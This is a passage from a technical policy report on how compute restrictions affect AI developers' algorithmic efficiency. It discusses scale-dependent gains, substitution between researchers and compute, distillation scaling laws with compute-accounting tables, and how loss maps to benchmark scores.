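In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements behind that number. They began with ablations, which are experiments that replace one part of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest reduction, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation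 step, which keeps the model's internal values within a steady range, from after each layer's main calculations to before them. Using the optimiser AdamW instead of the older SGD reduced the compute needed 1.67-fold, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from LSTMs to Transformers, gives a 21.7-fold gain. A direct comparison of an LSTM with a modern Transformer found only a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each ablation overstates the contribution of the part it replaces, because the other parts don't fit the replacement and this does extra damage. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers raises the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times too small.

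Scale accounts for most of the difference, since the 7.9-fold gap between the LSTM and the Transformer widens to 29-fold at a lower loss. The fitted compute exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Both are below Chinchilla's 0.154, but Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and text. Because the two curves keep diverging, the Transformer's advantage becomes very large at 2023 compute levels.

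The other scale-dependent change is the switch from the 2020 advice on model size to Chinchilla's equal scaling of parameters and data. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch saves only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP but about 18-fold at 10^24. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they reconstruct the total like this:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
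|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 advice to Chinchilla's split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes worth the same at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. That gain is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the original 22,000-fold gain. Better data, tokenizers and many small improvements could explain the remaining 6.5-fold difference, as could errors in the exponents.

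Those errors could be large. The models were small and the biggest runs used only around 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the table depends on extrapolating across almost five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the logarithmic gain in every test of the exponents, so that conclusion is more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate.

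When efficiency gains depend on scale, it is also easy to count the same effect twice. Measured against the LSTM, the Transformer's efficiency grows as its compute to the power 0.39, so a tenfold cut in compute amounts to a 24-fold cut in effective compute. On the LSTM's curve, that 24-fold cut raises the reducible loss by 24%. A tenfold cut on the Transformer's own curve raises it by the same 24%, because the Transformer's steeper exponent already includes the effect. Applying the 24-fold cut to the Transformer's curve would wrongly predict a rise of 35%. The elasticity e therefore has to be measured against the same baseline as the scaling law it is used with.

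### Yearly rates and what they assume

Most forecasts use a single yearly rate of efficiency improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2- to 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure the compute needed to reach a given loss, while some of the higher estimates measure the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, and post-training also raises benchmark scores.

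*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It assumes that capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. To separate the two, it estimates k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and finds an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise in capability from compute alone would require multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

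The estimate is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20, which implies a rate of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12, which implies 20-fold. The full range is 1 to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40-fold.

The calculation also assumes that k is the same at all scales and dates. Ho and colleagues note that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a rate measured on the largest models overstates what a developer limited to smaller ones would have gained.

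Efficiency gains that come from better data should survive a restriction better than gains that depend on scale, because a developer that loses chips keeps the datasets it has already built. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments and found that better datasets had contributed more than better recipes. They say it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered little. Small experiments would understate the benefit of any model change that helps mainly at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the measured gain may come from data quality, but warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates by close to an order of magnitude.

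### The case that scarcity makes developers more efficient

A developer with few chips has a stronger reason to save compute and may also take more technical risks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that leading companies tend to stay with proven recipes because a failed training run costs them many times more.

DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity leading to more efficient algorithms. It adapted its software to the H800's slow links. It also developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model stores about earlier text, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question instead of training a separate model to judge them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's earlier o1 took about ten times as much.

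This is weak evidence that scarcity caused the savings. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning training worked, so DeepSeek could skip some of the search, and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with more chips. Its inventions also took a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the published experiments behind its mixture-of-experts design, its attention method and its version of multi-token prediction each used between 1 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The attention experiments alone would have occupied all 2,048 of V3's chips for about two and a half days at the speed of V3's training. A much tighter restriction might have prevented that work.

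### Experiments need chips too

Developers spend most of their research compute on something other than the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared company accounts with estimates of the cost of each company's final training runs:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
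| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments usually run at lower utilisation than final runs, so their share of the operations is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

If a company could simply copy the leaders' methods, it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but its share would fall to about 12% without one video model. Z.ai, which also trails the leaders, has a share close to OpenAI's. Because the data cover three companies and have wide error margins, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about copying. But the figures make it unlikely that Chinese companies have stopped needing their own experiments.

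Copying still matters. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months and with about half the compute, and several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. But Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Working out a rival's method takes time, a new training run may take another three months, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Companies with many chips can also copy companies with few, especially those that publish their models. Companies with few chips don't seem to invent faster either. OpenAI and Google, which have many, developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

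This argument is about the gap between companies. A forecast of one restricted developer's capability must also count methods copied from abroad, which raise its efficiency even if they raise everyone else's equally. If published research supplies most of a developer's new methods, its g depends little on its own chips, and e should be close to zero. A restriction on all developers at once would remove much of that supply, as would greater secrecy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that proprietary methods could slow efficiency gains for smaller developers, and Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find up to 61-fold differences in the compute that models need for the same capability.

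### Replacing compute with researchers

A company short of chips can hire more researchers to choose and design its experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. σ is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a shortage of one does limited harm. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back research. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

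Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in ordinary units, σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it points to nearly perfect complements.

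Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But their largest models grew so fast that an experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to wages.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute in 2024 as on its final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates, especially the one based on large experiments. The finding of substitution is also fragile, because calculating compute prices differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.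 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

An example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose a developer's methods become three times as efficient each year, compute has a weight of one third in its research and staff two thirds, and the speed of improvement is proportional to research effort. Now suppose the developer loses nine tenths of its research compute but keeps its staff.

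| σ | Research effort left | Efficiency gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 62% | 2.0-fold |
| 0.89 | 43% | 1.6-fold |
| 0 | 10% | 1.1-fold |

Even with σ at zero, the developer's methods after a year are 2.7 times less efficient than they would otherwise have been, a smaller setback than the tenfold loss of compute. This efficiency gap would grow in later years. The results also depend on the weight given to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of two thirds on compute, research effort in the top row would fall to 32% instead of 62%.

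The bottom row applies only if the number of large experiments falls tenfold, as it would if a developer kept its final runs at full size and took the whole cut out of research. If a chip shortage instead shrank its largest models and its research budget in proportion, the developer could run as many experiments near the size of its largest model as before, and research effort in Whitfill and Wu's second version would not fall. A cap on training runs that did not limit the developer's chips would increase the number of such experiments.

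AI agents do research work but run on chips, so as they take over more of that work, a chip restriction will increasingly reduce labour as well as experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But agents do not yet fully replace researchers. In a test by the evaluator METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than human researchers' progress did.

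### Inventions that would fit under a hard cap

Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute and hardware used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible under a separate cap of eight H100s per developer. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, mostly because they perform the same calculations more efficiently, so testing them doesn't require a full training run. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware.

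The catalogue is less reassuring about recent innovations, which took more compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s at 50% utilisation could perform in under three hours. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts experiments would take the same eight chips almost a year. All eight innovations from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2, so the compute cap would have excluded them. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

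These figures measure how much compute researchers used, and under a cap they might have managed with less. On the other hand, Barnett counts only the experiments in each paper, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the omitted work is substantial.

Counting innovations also weights them equally, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain to two changes. The Transformer is evidence that researchers can make a major discovery with very little compute. Recognising the value of such a discovery is harder, because a developer limited to small training runs may discard a method that helps only in large ones.

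### Whether research would change direction

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because so much of the past gain depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute grows.

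*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the importance of scale-dependent algorithms as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would not work. This makes sense because a developer that discovers nothing new can still gain by using its existing methods at larger scale.

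Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs. Under a lasting shortage, research might shift towards such methods, as it may have done when cotton or rare earths became scarce. Past values of f(C) would then be a poor guide because they partly reflect what developers expected, as Lucas argued about other historical relationships.

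No study has measured this change of direction in AI, so the forecast has to depend on how long the restriction is expected to last. For roughly the first year, a developer keeps the methods it already has, and its efficiency is likely to grow more slowly unless it can copy enough from others. This favours a value of e between zero and an upper limit of 0.31, which follows from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate with staff held fixed. The limit rises to about 0.6 if compute has the larger weight in research. A negative e, meaning that scarcity raises efficiency above what it would otherwise have been, is worth testing for a restriction that developers expect to last many years.

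## Accounting for capability learned from stronger models

A developer short of chips can copy other companies' published methods, and it can also train its model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Part of the student's capability then comes from compute that someone else used to train the teacher, which is not included in the student's compute total.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

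Ordinary training text shows a model only one continuation at a time. After "The capital of Australia is", the next word may be "Canberra". A teacher instead assigns a probability to every token it knows, perhaps 90% to Canberra and 6% to Sydney. In distillation on output probabilities, the student learns to match this whole list. Its loss at each position is

−Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where p(a) and q(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In ordinary training, p is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The teacher's list carries more information, such as which wrong answers are nearly right, so the student can learn from less text. But a company that buys access to a rival's model does not usually get the full list.

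In distillation on generated text, the teacher model writes answers and the student model trains on them as it would on any other document. Each word is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it carries less information than the full list of those probabilities. However, the answers can include step-by-step solutions that are rare on the web, and the developer can discard the wrong ones.

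DeepSeek made smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on about 800,000 generated examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 tokens per example, that is 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating them with R1 took about 3 × 10^20. Training R1 took about 5,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning the student. A full count of the student's training compute would add the pre-training of its Qwen base model but would still leave out R1.

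Some of this inherited compute is impossible to trace. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

### A scaling law for distillation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how a student model's loss depends on its teacher. The students learned from the teachers' output probabilities. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, with teachers and students using different parts of the dataset. The researchers varied the student's size and data with a fixed teacher, varied the teacher with a fixed student, and paired ten teachers with students of five sizes.

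The teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through the teacher's own loss, L_T. A small teacher with long training was as useful as a large one with short training if both had the same loss. The fitted law is:

L_S = L_T + G × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L_O))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_S is the student's loss, N_S its parameter count and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. L_O is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on that many tokens. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the runs. The part in round brackets in the first line resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' penalties for limited size and data, and G sets how much those penalties matter for a given teacher. The law predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

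As the teacher improves, L_T falls but G rises. The student benefits up to a point, but beyond it a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues reproduced it in a simplified mathematical model, where a strong teacher's outputs contain patterns that the student cannot represent, and trying to match them makes the student worse at learning the patterns it can. The more capable the student, the better the teacher can be before this happens.

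For a developer with a small budget, losing the best teacher may therefore do little harm if the second best is still available. This conclusion is tentative because the law comes from small models trained to predict web text. Most of them scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so the experiments provide little evidence about reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to apply to generated text too, but they did not test this. They did find that students that learned only the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, while those that learned the full probabilities did not.

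### Why it matters whether the teacher already exists

With the usual shortcuts, the compute behind a student has three parts:

total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

These are the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's own training. N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. Which parts a developer has to supply the compute for depends on its situation. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, with a teacher the size of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens).

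| Situation | Parts counted | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's predictions are already in storage | Student training | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| The teacher exists, but the developer has to run it | Student training and predictions | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| The developer trains a teacher and reuses its predictions for many students | Student training and teacher training | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| The developer trains a teacher for this student alone | All three | 7.9 × 10^23 |

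In the first two situations, Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. Above that budget, the advantage disappears. The student's size limits how low its loss can go under either method, and a poorly chosen teacher can keep the loss above that limit.

Distillation never did better than ordinary training when the teacher's training was counted. It would be strange if learning from an imperfect copy of the data took less compute overall than learning from the data itself. Distillation saves compute by reusing training that someone has already done, so a developer that wants one model and has no teacher should train the model directly.

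Distillation took about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training for a student with 500 million parameters and a target loss of 2.4, and about half for a student with 10 billion parameters and a target loss of 2.2. The paper presents these figures as including the teacher's training, which contradicts its finding that distillation saves no compute when that training is counted. They more likely apply when the teacher already exists. If so, distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.

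### How much students gain in practice

Savings on particular tasks can be much larger. These are the scores that Epoch AI lists for R1 and four of its students on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
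| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A forecaster who looked only at MATH would conclude that a model can shrink 25-fold with little loss of capability. Epoch AI estimates that the R1 students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach their GPQA scores, and several orders of magnitude less to reach their MATH scores.

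DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning instead of on R1's answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that version reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled version. The advantage of distillation varies a good deal between companies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives DeepSeek's distilled model an average of 71.6 across several benchmarks, against 58.5 for reinforcement learning alone. For a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, the averages were 60.7 with distillation and 58.9 with reinforcement learning alone. The two companies used different teachers and training methods, so one company's gain is a poor guide to another's.

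A student model may need very little text from its teacher to learn a narrow task. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model on R1's solutions to 920 past AIME problems. The resulting model beat three models that other teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. The fine-tuning made five passes over the solutions. If each solution were 10,000 tokens long, this would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or five hours on a single H100 at 50% utilisation.

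Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for broad capability several-fold. Its evidence is indirect, because it comes from counts of tokens and parameters, which don't convert neatly into compute. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI also describes the R1 students as having learned from probabilities, whereas Busbridge and colleagues class them as trained on generated text, which fits DeepSeek's use of written examples. The law above therefore can't confirm the gains in the table.

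Epoch AI thinks distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute but doesn't close it. Epoch would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of capabilities. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models are often weaker at tasks that depend on remembering facts. Developers will probably still need to do their own reinforcement learning after distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* also suggests that developers who want to surpass the teacher will need it.

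### How the gain depends on policy

All of these savings require a stronger model and access to it. Let d be the factor by which a teacher reduces the compute a developer needs, so that effective compute is C × g × d, with g now covering only the developer's other methods. If d is 3, in line with Epoch AI's "several-fold", a tenfold cut in compute can have very different effects:

| Access to a teacher | Fall in effective compute |
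|---|---|
| The developer uses a teacher before and after the cut | 10-fold |
| It starts to use one only after the cut | 3.3-fold |
| It loses its teacher at the same time as its compute | 30-fold |

The table assumes that d is the same at both levels of compute and that g does not change. As the first row shows, distillation can improve a restricted developer's models without softening the effect of the cut. It softens the effect only if the developer starts using it, or uses it more, because of the cut.

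Distillation also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose one company has ten times the compute of another, and only the smaller one uses a teacher. If d is 3 and their methods are otherwise equal, their effective compute differs by 3.3-fold. A forecaster who plots capability against each company's own compute will measure a slope of about 0.52b instead of b, and will underestimate how much capability either company would lose if its compute were cut but its access to teachers stayed the same.

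Whether d is structural depends on the policy. A chip control on one country's developers does not weaken teacher models elsewhere, which may keep improving because their developers still have chips. A worldwide cap on training runs would leave existing teacher models available but hold back stronger ones, so the most advanced developers would have no better model to learn from. Limits on access to teacher models affect d directly. Even without a new law, leading companies could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

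A developer that lost access to a stronger model would keep the text it had already collected, so it would not lose the gain all at once. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of training on the outputs of Anthropic's model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. This text loses value as newer models overtake the one that produced it.

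The remaining gain also depends on which other teacher models a developer can use. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access. If those models are nearly as useful as teachers, Moonshot has lost little. A forecaster should therefore compare the lost teacher with the best one still available, rather than with no teacher.

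### The reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The same Reuters report, which The Business Times published on 26 November 2026, gives some early evidence of what happens when developers lose access. Its sources are unnamed people familiar with the companies, who mention two different causes.

| Reported delay | Cause the sources give | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 | Partly better safeguards against distillation, according to one person | Had happened |
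| GLM-5.5 may slip from the end of the year to early 2027 or later | The new US rule on remote access to chips | Expected |
| Moonshot's interval between major releases may grow from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing power | Would happen only if Moonshot lost that access |

Only the first delay is evidence about distillation, and the source did not say how much time the safeguards had added. GLM-5.5 is also very large, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and its size could itself cause delays. The remote access rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of the missed November date.

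Moonshot's estimate is about compute. If each new model takes a fixed amount of work and chips are the main limit, doubling the interval between releases implies that the company does about half of that work on overseas chips. Moonshot might instead release smaller models on the old schedule, in which case the restriction would reduce their capability rather than delay them.

Z.AI has kept releasing models despite the delay to GLM-5.5. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Forecasters need to account for both this improvement and the delay.

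### A rule for counting the teacher's compute

A forecaster should record three amounts separately for every distilled model: the student's own training, the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs, and the teacher's training. How to combine them depends on the purpose:

- To add up the compute behind a group of models, count each teacher once, however many students it has.
- To forecast a policy that leaves the teacher available, count the student's training and any teacher outputs that the developer still has to produce, but not the teacher's training.
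- To forecast a policy that takes the teacher away, count the compute for the cheapest remaining way to reach the same capability.

In a hypothetical example, a teacher model with 200 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It then generates 2 trillion tokens of text, using another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and three student models each train on all of that text.

| Student's parameters | Own training | Own training and all the teacher's text | With the teacher's training added in full | With a third of the text and of the teacher's training |
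|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 9.2 × 10^23 | 1.29 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 billion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.32 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 60 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.35 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Sum of the column | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The total compute used was 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the students' own training compute misses more than 90% of this, while adding the teacher's full training compute to each student gives almost three times the correct total. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among the students gives the right total, but the shares do not show what any student would lose without the teacher. If the teacher also serves paying users, a forecaster may want to assign part of its training compute to that use.

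Suppose now that a policy cuts off the developer's access to the teacher before it has collected any of the text. Training a replacement teacher would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but losing access may add less than that to the compute the developer needs. Assume that ordinary training could produce equally capable students using an average of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP each, twice what it takes to distill each one separately. Training all three directly would then take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half as much as training a new teacher and distilling it. Training a new teacher would require less compute only if the developer needed seven or more such students. A large company that needs many models could justify training a new teacher, while a small one would do better to train its few models directly or find another teacher.

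## Checking whether the same loss still means the same capability

A forecaster who has predicted a restricted developer's loss still needs the loss-to-capability map, the relation between a model's loss and its scores on tasks, to predict what the model could do. If the restriction changes this map, the forecast can be wrong about capability even if it predicts the loss correctly.

### The two-step forecast

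The usual method first predicts loss from compute with a scaling law and then predicts a task score from loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a common version that uses the loss on the benchmark's own questions instead of on general text. The second step converts the loss, L, to a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(s × (L − m)))

The floor is the score from guessing, m is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and s sets how steep the curve is. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this step assumes that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task and that the S-curve is the right shape.

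The curve's shape matters for policy. A tenfold cut in compute from Chinchilla's level raises the loss from about 1.94 to about 2.04. Suppose a developer's model takes three invented tests, each with four answer options, a ceiling of 100% and s = 10.

| Test | Halfway loss, m | Score at a loss of 1.94 | Score at a loss of 2.04 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.35 | 98.8% | 96.8% | −2.0 |
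| Medium | 1.99 | 71.7% | 53.3% | −18.4 |
| Hard | 1.63 | 28.2% | 26.2% | −2.0 |

Every row has the same restriction and the same rise in loss, but a forecaster who looked only at the easy test or only at the hard one would conclude that the restriction hardly mattered. Errors in the loss forecast also have a larger effect near the middle of the curve, where an error of 0.01 moves the predicted score by almost 2 points.

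The Marin project used this method for Delphi, its series of open models. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, the team predicted the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. Benchmark scores were harder to predict, because models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score close to chance. The team therefore forecast a smoother quantity, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and converted it to a score with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models. That conversion works only if a given value of the quantity corresponds to the same score in Delphi as in the other models.

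Forecasters can also predict benchmark accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For each of 12 benchmarks, the researchers fitted −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are specific to the benchmark. Fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the formula predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2.0 points and a worst error of 5.6 points, on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step forecasts, from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy, do worse because the errors of each step compound. Their own fits left out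 runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the formula needs models that can already do some of the task. For a restriction, the two-step method may still be useful even if it is somewhat less accurate, because a forecaster can find out which step failed when the forecast is wrong.

### Models trained on the same data

The best evidence for a stable relation between loss and capability comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), changing one feature of the training at a time. Model size, optimiser settings and the length of text a model reads at once had almost no effect on the relation between loss on general text and loss on tasks. The tokenizer and the architecture had little effect. Even Mamba, which keeps a running memory as the LSTM does, followed nearly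 the same curves as Llama, a Transformer. Changing the training data moved the curves substantially, and even just removing duplicates from one dataset moved them slightly.

These results are for models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is general web text, and Pile UC is a mixed collection with its copyrighted parts removed. MMLU is an exam-style test covering many subjects.

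| Model and training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tasks | Loss on MMLU | Average loss on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 4.49 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 4.32 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 4.65 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 4.68 |
| Llama, Pile UC | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.74 |
| Mamba, Pile UC | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 4.76 |

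The two Llama models with a loss of 3.58 on general text differ by 0.74 on the tasks. The Pile UC models have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu models. Most of the gap between the two Llamas comes from MMLU, however. On the other four tests they differ by only 0.16, about the same as the difference between Llama and Mamba when both train on FineWeb-Edu, and the C4 model is slightly better on two of the four. So the effect of data depends heavily on the task, which a single average doesn't show.

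The study measured the loss on the correct answer rather than the score, which also depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers. The team's own models were small and were not trained beyond Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, and none of the comparisons tested synthetic text.

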